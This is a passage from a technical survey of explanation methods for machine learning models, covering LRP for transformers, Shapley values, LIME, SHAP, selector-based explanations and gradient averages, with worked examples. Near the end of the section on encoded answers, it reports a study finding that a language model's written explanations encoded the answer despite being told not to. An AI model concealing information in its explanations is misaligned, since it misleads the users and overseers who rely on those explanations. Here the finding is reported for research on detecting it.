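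AttnLRP scored highest in every column, but its new attention rules made little difference for photographs. Switching CP-LRP from the ε-rule to the γ-rule raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the new rules added only 0.13. The image model's noisy gradients caused most of the difference. The language models had no visible noise, so Achtibat and colleagues used the γ-rule only for images, where its setting still needs adjustment. In the language models, the new attention rules clearly improved the scores.

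LRP also gives every neuron inside the network a relevance. A small language model completed the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and Achtibat and colleagues found that a neuron active in sentences about cold was highly relevant. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. Both neurons can therefore influence the output, but strongly amplifying a neuron might have that effect even if the neuron played little part in the original prediction.

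Later comparisons were less uniform. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used grammar to test explanations. A model chooses between the singular and plural form of a verb, and the explanation should highlight the verb's subject. They explained the difference between the model's scores for the two forms and recorded how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. ALTI-Logit, another method that divides up the output score, traces relevance back through the attention layers but stops when it reaches the other layers.

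| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 87% | 69% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| Size of the gradient | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |

The best method depends on the model, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The test also assumes that a model which picks the right verb form does so because of the subject. If a model relied on another word, a correct explanation would score badly.

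Arras and colleagues also showed that one can compute AttnLRP as gradient times input on a slightly modified network. The modification leaves every output unchanged but blocks part of the gradient, for example half of it at each product. Their method ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

### One function, two explanations

A more basic defect of AttnLRP is that its attributions can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs, even when the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, the equal split gives 12 to $x_3$ and 6 to each of the others. If it first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$, $x_1$ receives the 12. Integrated gradients avoid this problem because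 they depend only on the function.

You et al. confirmed it with two simplified attention networks that classified handwritten digits using the same weights but multiplied their matrices in different orders. The two sets of AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79. These networks had no softmax, which prevents this reordering in a standard transformer.

They then compared explanations of the language model BERT with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is removed. On short film reviews, CP-LRP's correlation with these scores was 0.52 and AttnLRP's was 0.22. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. You and colleagues blame the softmax rule in particular, because it relies on the slope at the actual attention scores, which can be a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed entirely.

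Leave-one-out scores are themselves a debatable standard. Removing one token at a time can miss words that can replace each other. In the removal test that You and colleagues also ran, AttnLRP separated relevant from irrelevant tokens slightly better than leave-one-out on the short reviews (0.83 against 0.78) and much better on the long ones (6.36 against 3.14). The results therefore show that the LRP variants measure different things, but not which variant describes the model better.

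### Position, and the uses of relevance

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions of LRP discarded the relevance of this information. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector, and the ordinary rule for sums can divide the relevance between the two. Many newer models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so Bakish and colleagues derived a rule that also assigns some of the relevance to the rotation.

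When LLaMa 3 answered multiple-choice questions, the new method improved two removal scores by about 3% and 8% compared with AttnLRP. Using the relevance of position alone worked about as well as AttnLRP. For image transformers, the new method identified unimportant parts of a picture better than AttnLRP, but it did worse in half the tests that removed the most important parts first. Its final scores add up only the positive shares, so they generally no longer sum to the output.

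Rules written for particular layers also need revision whenever the architecture changes. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead defines rules for the basic operations that the software records while it runs a model.

By 2026, researchers were using AttnLRP as a component in other work. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies it to the errors of language models, giving up strict conservation for better results in faithfulness tests. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes token relevance while a model produces its answer. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the rule for products to the model's weights and uses their relevance to guide further training.

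Scoring weights in this way resembles the pruning methods of 1990. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an earlier adaptation of LRP to transformers, resembled them even more closely. It stopped the propagation before it reached the inputs and scored attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within a layer. Many of these heads turned out to be unnecessary.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) returns to the average view for inputs as well. It explains individual forecasts with AttnLRP, then averages the absolute relevance of each input over many samples. The result serves as a proxy for the mean squared derivative, which is also the basis of the sensitivity maps from brain imaging. For the two inputs of the small network, this average would be 1 for $x_1$ and 4.5 for $x_2$, which hides the zero for $x_1$ at $(2, 1)$.

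## Explaining a prediction by removing or varying inputs

Gradients and LRP require access to a model's internal calculations. Other methods need only its outputs. They change the input, run the model again and compare the results. This works for any kind of model, but most models need a value for every feature, so these methods can't simply leave one out. Each method therefore has to define what it means for a feature to be absent, and its explanations depend on that definition.

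*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 such methods by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they turn the measurements into a result for each feature. The 26 include permutation importance, which scores features over a whole dataset, but the methods below explain the model's output for one input.

### Omitted evidence

Absence causes no difficulty in a Bayesian belief network, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Such a network can calculate the probability of a diagnosis from whatever findings are available, so one removes a finding by treating it as unobserved. Baehrens and colleagues describe how Suermondt (1992) measured the cost of omitting one finding $E_i$:

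$$H^-(E_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} P(d_j \mid E)\,\log\frac{P(d_j \mid E)}{P(d_j \mid E \setminus E_i)}$$

Here $E$ is the full set of findings and $d_1, \dots, d_N$ are the possible diagnoses. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability 0.9 given all the findings. If the probability falls to 0.5 without the blood test, omitting the test has a score of 0.37. If it falls to 0.85 without the fever, omitting the fever has a score of 0.01. Both scores depend on this patient's findings, so they explain one prediction. But the scores have no sign, so they don't show whether a finding counted for or against the disease. If omitting a finding *raises* the probability to 0.98, that finding counted against the disease, yet its score is 0.08, higher than the fever's.

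In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko applied the idea to trained classifiers, either retraining without the omitted feature or replacing it with neutral values. According to Baehrens and colleagues, they compared the predictions by the difference in probability, log-odds or information. All three measures have a sign and rank the features in the same order within one prediction, but they can disagree between predictions. For example, a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is much smaller than a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 in probability, but almost six times larger in log-odds.

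Removing one feature at a time can miss the joint effect of several features. For example, a model might raise an alarm when either of two warning signs is present. If both are present, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. In the switch example, the scores instead overstate the total effect. For the input $g = 0$, $x_1 = 1.5$, $x_2 = -2$, the local permutation scores calculated earlier (0, −2 and −3.15 for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $g$) add up to −5.15, although the output is only 2 below its average of 0.

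Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2008) instead proposed measuring the prediction for every subset of the features. This work led to a method called IME, of which Covert and colleagues list two versions. The 2009 version trained separate models, while the 2010 version kept one model and averaged its output over values of the absent features, treating all values as equally likely. Both versions summarised the results with the Shapley value.

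### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced his formula in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation, the features are the players. Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the others vary. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

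The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$ in a random ordering of the features. So $\phi_j$ is the change in $v$ from adding feature $j$, averaged over all orderings.

This is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the actual output and the average output.
- **Symmetry:** two features that change $v$ equally for every subset get equal scores.
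- **Null player:** a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) made uniqueness a central argument for explanations of this type. But the scores are unique only once $v$ is fixed. The axioms do not specify which values the absent features should take, and a different choice produces different scores.

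### Credit for a feature that has no influence

If we average the absent features over their distribution, the switch input $g = 0$, $x_1 = 1.5$, $x_2 = -2$ has these subset values:

| Features kept at their actual values | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1.35 |
| $x_2$ | −0.2 |
| $g$ | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1.15 |
| $g$ and $x_1$ | 0 |
| $g$ and $x_2$ | −2 |
| all three | −2 |

For example, when only $x_1$ is known, the output is 1.5 for 90% of switch positions. For the rest it is $x_2$, which averages 0, so the average output is $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$.

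Adding $x_1$ before $g$ raises the value by 1.35, whether or not $x_2$ is already there. Adding it after $g$ changes nothing. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so $\phi_{x_1} = 0.675$. Adding $x_2$ changes the value by −0.2 before $g$ and by −2 after it, so $\phi_{x_2} = -1.1$. Adding the switch $g$ changes the value by 0 if it comes first (two orders), −1.35 if it follows only $x_1$ (one order), −1.8 if it follows only $x_2$ (one order) and −3.15 if it comes last (two orders). The average over the six orders is $\phi_g = -1.575$. The three scores add up to −2.

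Although $x_1$ has no effect on the output while $g$ is 0, it gets a score of 0.675, because the method averages over inputs where $g$ is 1. The null-player axiom does not prevent this, since $x_1$ does change $v$ when $g$ is absent. The model is the sum of $g x_1$ and $(1-g) x_2$, so by additivity the score of $x_1$ comes entirely from the term $g x_1$. That term is 0 at this input and 0 on average, which leaves nothing to explain, but the Shapley value still assigns +0.675 to $x_1$ and −0.675 to $g$.

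One can defend these numbers as a contrastive explanation of why this output is 2 below the population average. In the population, a high $x_1$ usually means a high output. Someone who learned only that $x_1 = 1.5$ would expect an output of 1.35, and would drop that expectation on learning that the switch is off. The positive score for $x_1$ reflects the first step, and part of the negative score for $g$ reflects the second.

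The psychology behind removal methods supports only part of this defence. Covert and colleagues trace the methods to subtractive counterfactual reasoning, in which people judge a cause by imagining the situation without it, and to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one respect. If the rest of the input stays at its actual values, Mill's method gives $x_1$ a score of zero. $x_1$ receives credit only because the Shapley value also compares cases in which the switch is unknown.

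The number is correct for the contrastive question, but it is easy to misread. If the output were a credit score, an applicant who saw +0.675 next to $x_1$ might try to raise $x_1$ further, which would have no effect. Regional methods try to avoid such misleading attributions by explaining groups of similar inputs separately. Impossibility theorems show that the risk is not limited to this example.

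### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. Instead of removing features one by one, it creates many variations of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple model to the results. Samek and colleagues write the linear version as

$$\min_{v} \int \big[f(\xi) - v^\top \xi\big]^2 \, dp_x(\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is a variation of the input, $p_x$ is a distribution concentrated around $x$, and $v$ now stands for the weights of the linear model. The contribution of feature $i$ is $v_i x_i$. The simple model can use features of its own, such as the presence or absence of a word, and a limit on how many it uses makes the explanation shorter. According to Covert and colleagues, LIME replaces the absent parts of an image with a default value, while in tables it draws replacement values from a distribution.

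Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue for treating the model as a black box. Developers can then choose the most accurate model, compare explanations across models, and describe the input in terms that users understand, even if the model uses different features.

LIME's result depends on what counts as a nearby input. Suppose we vary the features of our switch input independently, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ centred on their actual values and $g = 1$ in a share $q$ of cases. The best linear fit, including a constant, has weights $q$ for $x_1$, $1 - q$ for $x_2$ and 3.5 for $g$. If we rarely flip the switch, say with $q = 0.05$, then $x_1$ has almost no weight. If we draw $g$ from the whole population, so that $q = 0.9$, the weights of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.9 and 0.1, as one would expect from an average over all inputs, although LIME is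 supposed to be local.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, applies the Shapley value to single predictions and provides practical ways to estimate it. As Samek and colleagues explain, its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, samples subsets of the features, measures the output for each and fits a linear model to these outputs. It resembles LIME, except that the subset weights come from Shapley's formula. With three features, these weights are equal for the six subsets with one or two features, and the fit must be exact for the empty and the full set. Fitting the values in the table above under these conditions gives exactly 0.675, −1.1 and −1.575.

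### The choice of reference distribution

The reference for these Shapley values is the population over which we average the absent features. Let $p$ be the share of that population in which $g = 1$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ still averaging 0. For the same input, the Shapley values are then $0.75p$ for $x_1$, $-(2 - p)$ for $x_2$ and $-1.75p$ for $g$:

| Reference population | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
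| all inputs ($p = 0.9$) | 0.675 | −1.1 | −1.575 |
| half with each switch position ($p = 0.5$) | 0.375 | −1.5 | −0.875 |
| only inputs with $g = 0$ ($p = 0$) | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms and adds up to −2. The last row removes the puzzling credit for $x_1$, but the switch also scores zero because every input in that population has the same value of $g$. That row would suit someone who takes the switch position for granted, but explaining why the model used $x_2$ at all requires a population that contains both positions.

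For a linear model with independent features, such as the lender's, the Shapley values equal the contributions measured from the population average, so Anna's scores do not change.

When features depend on each other, one must choose how to draw the absent features from the population, as well as the population itself. One can draw them without regard to the features that are present (the marginal distribution), or draw only values that occur together with the present features (the conditional distribution). Covert and colleagues report that SHAP allows both and that Kernel SHAP uses the marginal distribution. They argue for the conditional distribution, which they say is the only choice consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

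A small model illustrates what each choice costs. Let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$ in all real data, with an average of 0, and let the model be

$$f(x) = x_1 + 100\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

The second term is zero for every real input, so the output always equals $x_1$. For the input $(1, 1)$, using the marginal distribution gives $x_1$ a score of 51 and $x_2$ a score of −50. As with shuffling, these large numbers come entirely from inputs that never occur. Using the conditional distribution gives each feature a score of 0.5, which is more sensible here.

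Without the second term, the model is $f(x) = x_1$. The conditional scores are still 0.5 each, so a feature that the model no longer uses gets half the credit. The marginal scores are 1 and 0. An auditor checking whether a lender's formula uses a forbidden feature would need the marginal scores in this case, while the conditional scores describe how informative each feature is about the output. In the switch example the features are independent, so the two distributions give the same result.

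### Selecting features separately for each input

LIME and Kernel SHAP are slow because each explanation can take thousands of runs of the model. Chen, Song and colleagues instead trained a neural network to produce explanations in *Learning to Explain* (2018). Their method, L2X, uses feature selection to explain single predictions, selecting a fixed number $k$ of features for each input.

Chen and colleagues want the selected features $X_S$ to reveal as much as possible about the model's response $Y$. They maximise the mutual information $I(X_S; Y)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the ideal solution, the subset for an input $x$ is

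$$\arg\min_{S}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(Y \mid x_S)}\ \Big|\ x\right]$$

This is the subset that makes the model's actual response least surprising. For our switch input and $k = 2$, it is $g$ and $x_2$, which completely determine the output. When $g = 1$, it is $g$ and $x_1$. Selection on average instead kept $g$ and $x_1$ for every input.

Nobody can compute this optimum directly for a large model, so L2X approximates it with two networks:

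1. The selector receives the whole input and gives each feature a weight.
2. The method samples up to $k$ features according to these weights and sets the others to zero. During training it uses a smooth approximation of this step, so that gradients can pass through it.
3. The predictor receives the masked input and tries to reproduce the model's response.
4. Training adjusts both networks together to improve the predictor's guesses.

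Once trained, the selector explains a new input in one run. Chen and colleagues also designed an artificial data set for this task, where one feature determines which of two groups of four features affects the label.

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number of selected features vary from input to input. It uses a selector, a predictor and a baseline network. The method applies a penalty $\lambda$ for each selected feature, so the selector should include a feature only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

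### Hiding the answer in the selection

Because the selector receives the whole input and the predictor learns alongside it, the two networks can develop a code. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* They trained L2X on images of handwritten digits and let it select just one pixel per image. The predictor classified 96.0% of test images correctly. A single pixel's value contains almost no information about the digit, but the selector can encode the digit in the pixel's position. If it always picks one pixel for threes and another for fours, the predictor only has to learn which position corresponds to which digit.

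Jethani and colleagues prove that this is more than an accident of training. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution with a penalty for each selected feature never selects more than one. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (2017) had raised a related concern, that a network that generates explanations can end up producing one spurious explanation per class.

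A second result concerns control flow features, Jethani and colleagues' term for features such as $g$ that only determine which other features matter. They prove that jointly trained selectors do best by leaving these features out. In the switch example, the selector can pick $x_2$ when $g = 0$ and $x_1$ when $g = 1$. The predictor then outputs the value it receives, which is always correct. This selection uses one feature instead of two, but it doesn't show the user that the switch exists.

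Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In patients with chest pain, an abnormal value suggests using heart imaging to judge the risk of death, while a chest X-ray may be more informative if the value is normal. A selector could select the right image for each patient without selecting troponin. In three artificial data sets with a feature that similarly determines which others are relevant, L2X selected that feature for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%, although it mattered for every input.

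### Detecting encoded answers

One way to check the selected features is to train a new predictor on them and measure its accuracy, as the removal test ROAR does. But the new predictor can also learn to read a label encoded in the selection. *Don't be fooled* (2023) makes the same objection, that retraining can reward methods that encode the label in the locations of the removed features.

Jethani and colleagues therefore proposed EVAL-X, which trains the evaluating model on randomly chosen subsets. Each feature has a 50% chance of being visible, whatever the input, so the choice of features contains no information about the label during training. In the switch example, such an evaluator would respond to $x_2 = -2$ alone with −0.2, the value of $v(\{x_2\})$ in the table above, and the missing switch would show up as an error. Their explanation method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same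 way before rewarding the selector. The table compares the accuracies for handwritten digits, where a predictor that saw the whole image reached 97.8%:

| Method | Accuracy of the method's own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. INVASE's low figure may have a different cause. Jethani and colleagues noticed that it selected much the same pixels for every digit, and they suspected poor training. On the artificial data, REAL-X always selected the control flow feature, but up to 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE.

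Two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. This is a useful measure of whether the regions make sense to a doctor, but it does not establish that a given model relied on them.

EVAL-X can also miss selections that encode the prediction. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two deliberate ways of encoding a prediction in the words selected from a text. EVAL-X failed to detect the one based on the statistical association between words and labels at every length tested, from 10 to 100 tokens. On film reviews, the evaluator reached an accuracy of 83.7% with 10 of these tokens. Words that usually go with a label are real evidence for it, so an evaluator can predict well from them even if the selection encodes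 the prediction.

Part of the difficulty was that nobody had defined encoding in general. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supplied a definition based on conditional dependence. An explanation encodes if knowing *which* features it selected provides information about the target beyond the values of those features:

$$P(y \mid x_S,\ \text{selection} = S) \neq P(y \mid x_S)$$

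In the switch example, if we know only that $x_2 = -2$, there is a 90% chance that the output is something other than −2. If we also know that the selector chose $x_2$ because $g$ was 0, the output is certain to be −2, so selecting $x_2$ alone encodes. Selecting both $g$ and $x_2$ does not encode, because their values already determine the output.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, in *Demystifying Encoding*, also distinguish two standards for a test. A weak detector gives its best possible score only to an explanation that does not encode. A strong detector never ranks an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one. EVAL-X meets only the weak standard. In practice, short explanations rarely reach the best possible score, and below it EVAL-X can still rank an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one. Puli and colleagues prove that their own score, STRIPE-X, meets the strong standard.

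Taken literally, the strong standard also favours some useless explanations. A method that always selects the same irrelevant feature encodes nothing, so it must score at least as well as one that selects $x_2$ but not the switch. STRIPE-X can rule out hidden information, but a user still has to check that the selected features are informative.

Encoding can occur even without a specially trained selector. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (2024), Puli and colleagues applied STRIPE-X to explanations that a large language model had written for the sentiment of film reviews. They found that the explanations encoded the answer even though the model had been told to avoid encoding.

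## What averaging individual explanations keeps and loses

Explanations of individual predictions can be averaged over a whole data set. How much the average keeps of the individual explanations depends on how it handles their signs and how much the inputs differ. Averaging over smaller groups of similar inputs can keep more, but it requires deciding which inputs belong together.

### Four averages of the gradient

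The simplest summary of many gradients is their mean, which Baehrens and colleagues used to rank toxic substructures. Taking absolute values or squares before averaging stops opposite signs from cancelling. A fourth summary, the average gradient outer product, also records how the sensitivities to different features go together. It is a table with one row and one column per feature:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x^{(i)})\, \nabla f(x^{(i)})^\top$$

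The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the average product of the sensitivities to features $j$ and $k$. The diagonal therefore contains the mean squared gradients.

The table below gives all four averages for the product $f = x_1 x_2$ and for the switch example. Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Average | Formula | Product: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Switch: $x_1$, $x_2$, $g$ |
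|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \partial_j f(x^{(i)})$ | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 |
| Mean absolute gradient | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert\partial_j f(x^{(i)})\rvert$ | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.9, 0.1, 1.13 |
| Mean squared gradient | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\partial_j f(x^{(i)}))^2$ | 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.1, 2 |
| Outer product | $G$ | identity matrix | diagonal matrix with 0.9, 0.1, 2 |

The gradient of the product is $(x_2, x_1)$. Positive and negative values cancel, as in the simulated brain scans, so the mean gradient is zero for both features, which wrongly suggests that the output depends on neither. The other averages are not zero, and they rank the two features equally. But at the input $(2, 0.1)$ the gradient is $(0.1, 2)$, so the output is twenty times as sensitive to $x_2$ as to $x_1$.

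No method could recover that fact from these four averages alone. The model $f = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ has the gradient $(x_1, x_2)$ and the same four averages as the product. But at $(2, 0.1)$, its output is twenty times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$.

The factor of twenty applies to sensitivity, not to contributions. The product's output at $(2, 0.1)$ is 0.2, and each feature's Shapley value is 0.1 when the population is the reference, because the expected output stays at zero until both features are known.

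Two of the averages together do reveal *whether* the individual explanations differ, because

$$\text{mean squared gradient} = (\text{mean gradient})^2 + \text{variance of the gradient}$$

In a linear model the gradient is the same for every input, so its variance is zero. For $x_2$ in the switch example, the mean squared gradient is 0.1 and the squared mean is 0.01, so variation between inputs accounts for 90% of the mean squared gradient. For $x_1$ the share is 10%. A large share is a sign that the average describes few individual cases well, but it isn't enough to identify exceptions such as the steroids in the mutagenicity data.

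The entries for $g$ show that the ranking depends on units. The mean squared gradient ranks the switch first because moving $g$ by one unit flips it, while moving $x_1$ by one unit is an ordinary variation. The standard deviation of $g$ is 0.3, so measuring $g$ in standard deviations lowers its entry from 2 to $2 \times 0.3^2 = 0.18$, well below the 0.9 of $x_1$.

The entries off the diagonal add information that separate scores cannot provide. Take $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2/2$, which depends only on the difference between the features. Its outer product is

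$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The negative entries arise because raising one feature always has the opposite effect to raising the other. On average, the output varies most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which here is $(1, -1)$ up to scaling. Raising both features by the same amount leaves the output unchanged.

A zero off the diagonal is harder to interpret because it can have different causes. In the switch example, the entry for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is zero because the two features never affect the output at the same input. In the product example, both features affect the output at almost every input, but the entry is zero because positive and negative cases cancel.

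### The outer product as a way to learn features

Averages can still be useful for training a model even if they explain individual predictions poorly. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that neural networks learn which features to use by a process that the outer product describes. A version of the work appeared in *Science* in 2024. If $W$ is the weight matrix of a layer, they claim that after training

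$$W^\top W \propto \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top$$

where $h_i$ is what the layer receives for training example $i$, and the gradient is taken with respect to $h_i$. In the first layer, the diagonal of $W^\top W$ contains the sum of the squared weights attached to each input feature. The claim therefore means that the network gives large weights to features that strongly affect its output on average.

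They call this an ansatz, a working assumption with testable consequences. They prove it only in special cases, such as a network trained on a single example with its first layer starting at zero. The wider evidence is empirical. Across 121 classification tasks, the two sides of the formula had a median correlation above 0.85 in networks with five hidden layers. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) extends the idea to image networks by using gradients with respect to small patches.

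If the outer product captures what networks learn, one can give the same ability to a kernel machine, whose measure of similarity normally stays fixed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use the kernel

$$k_M(x, z) = \exp\Big(-\gamma\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M\,(x-z)}\Big)$$

where the matrix $M$ determines how much each feature, or combination of features, counts towards the distance between two inputs. A diagonal $M$ works like the length-scales of automatic relevance determination. Their algorithm, the recursive feature machine, has four steps:

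1. Set $M$ to the identity matrix, so that all features count equally.
2. Train a kernel machine with this $M$.
3. Compute the average gradient outer product of the trained machine over the training inputs, and make it the new $M$.
4. Return to step 2, usually for no more than ten rounds.

If a feature hardly affects the output, its entry in $M$ shrinks. Differences in that feature then matter less for similarity, which removes noise from the next round of training.

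The recursive feature machine averaged 85.4% accuracy on the 121 data sets, compared with 83.8% for the same type of kernel machine without step 3. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, averaged 82.0%, and a neural network averaged 79.4%. The 1.6-point difference between the two kernel machines is the best measure of what the learned matrix adds.

The matrix can also expose a fault that affects a whole data set. One network detected lipstick in celebrity photographs with 90.8% accuracy, but the diagonal of its outer product highlighted the eyes. Accuracy fell by 3.7% when Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, and by 27.2% when they replaced the eyes. The average was enough to reveal this fault because the network relied on the same region in many photographs, and that region occupied much the same pixels.

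But $M$ is the same for every input. In the switch example, the diagonal entries are 0.9 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$, so the kernel would weight a difference in $x_2$ one third as much as an equal difference in $x_1$, even for the 10% of inputs whose output depends on $x_2$ alone.

*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by dividing the data before learning the features. Its example is a function that depends on $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ when $x_0$ is positive and on $x_9$, $x_{11}$ and $x_{13}$ otherwise. A single recursive feature machine returns all seven features as one list. xRFM first splits the data on $x_0$, then learns the correct features for each half.

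xRFM finds a split by training a kernel machine on a sample of the data and taking the direction in which the machine's output varies most. It divides the data at the median along that direction and repeats this until every group is small enough, typically 60,000 examples or fewer. Each group then gets its own recursive feature machine and outer product.

The method beat 31 other methods on a benchmark of 100 regression data sets and ranked third on 200 classification data sets. In a model of taxi tips, pickup location was important for one group of rides and less important for another.

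The splits do not always separate inputs that need different explanations. With features on a common scale, the output of the switch example varies most along $x_1$, so xRFM would split the data at the median of $x_1$. Each half would still be 90% one kind of input and 10% the other. xRFM also does not split a dataset that has fewer examples than the maximum group size. The California housing data was this small, so Beaglehole and colleagues report one matrix for the whole state. They leave a comparison with Shapley values to future work.

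### Averaging Shapley values

With independent features and the population as the reference, the mean Shapley value of every feature is exactly zero, whatever the model. The scores measure departures from the average output, and those departures cancel over the population. Practitioners therefore average the absolute values:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert \phi_j(x^{(i)}) \rvert$$

This describes how strongly each feature moves the output, not whether it improves the predictions. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, measures the improvement. It keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the output with the reduction in error. For a set $S$ of known features, the value is

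$$v(S) = \text{error of the average prediction} - \text{error when only } S \text{ is known}$$

where the model's output, averaged over the unknown features, serves as the prediction. In the switch example, the errors worked out earlier for each set of features provide everything the formula needs:

| Feature | Mean absolute Shapley value | SAGE, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.72 | 0.855 |
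| $x_2$ | 0.08 | 0.055 |
| $g$ | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The SAGE scores add up to 1, the variance the model explains. Both methods give the same ranking, as expected for a model that makes no errors.

The mean absolute Shapley value and the SAGE score disagree when the model is wrong. In the earlier example, the model is $f(x) = x_1$ and the target is independent of $x_1$. The mean absolute Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.80, which correctly reflects that the output depends only on $x_1$. The SAGE score is −1, because using $x_1$ raises the squared error from 1 to 2. Shuffling $x_1$ gave a score of zero because it replaces one irrelevant value with another, whereas SAGE compares the model with one that always predicts the average.

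Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, tested which averages are better for feature selection. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on artificial data with six relevant features and repeated the selection on 100 random resamples. They also tested Shapley effects, which divide up the variance of the output:

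$$v(S) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

With 200 examples of the rarer class per feature, SAGE and Shapley effects usually selected exactly the six relevant features, while mean absolute Shapley values rarely did. With 100 examples per feature, all three methods almost always failed, even though the models classified the data almost perfectly in both cases.

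Shapley effects, which are based on the model's output, did about as well as SAGE, which is based on its error, so the test doesn't support the conclusion that selection works better with error-based scores. The result also comes only from artificial data.

### Four strategies for recognising a horse

Clustering explanations before summarising them can preserve differences that a single average removes. In an example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, a network recognised some ships in photographs by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, but the average of the relevance maps highlighted only the centre of the image, where ships tend to be.

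The average map for "horse" was more informative. For the Fisher vector classifier, it highlighted the bottom of the image and the lower left corner, because the source tags always appeared in that corner. But an average map cannot show whether the classifier relies on the corner a little in every image or heavily in a few.

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups:

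1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class, using LRP.
2. Shrink all maps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20 points.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside and few between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Each well-separated group produces an eigenvalue near zero, and a jump to larger values marks the end of the list.

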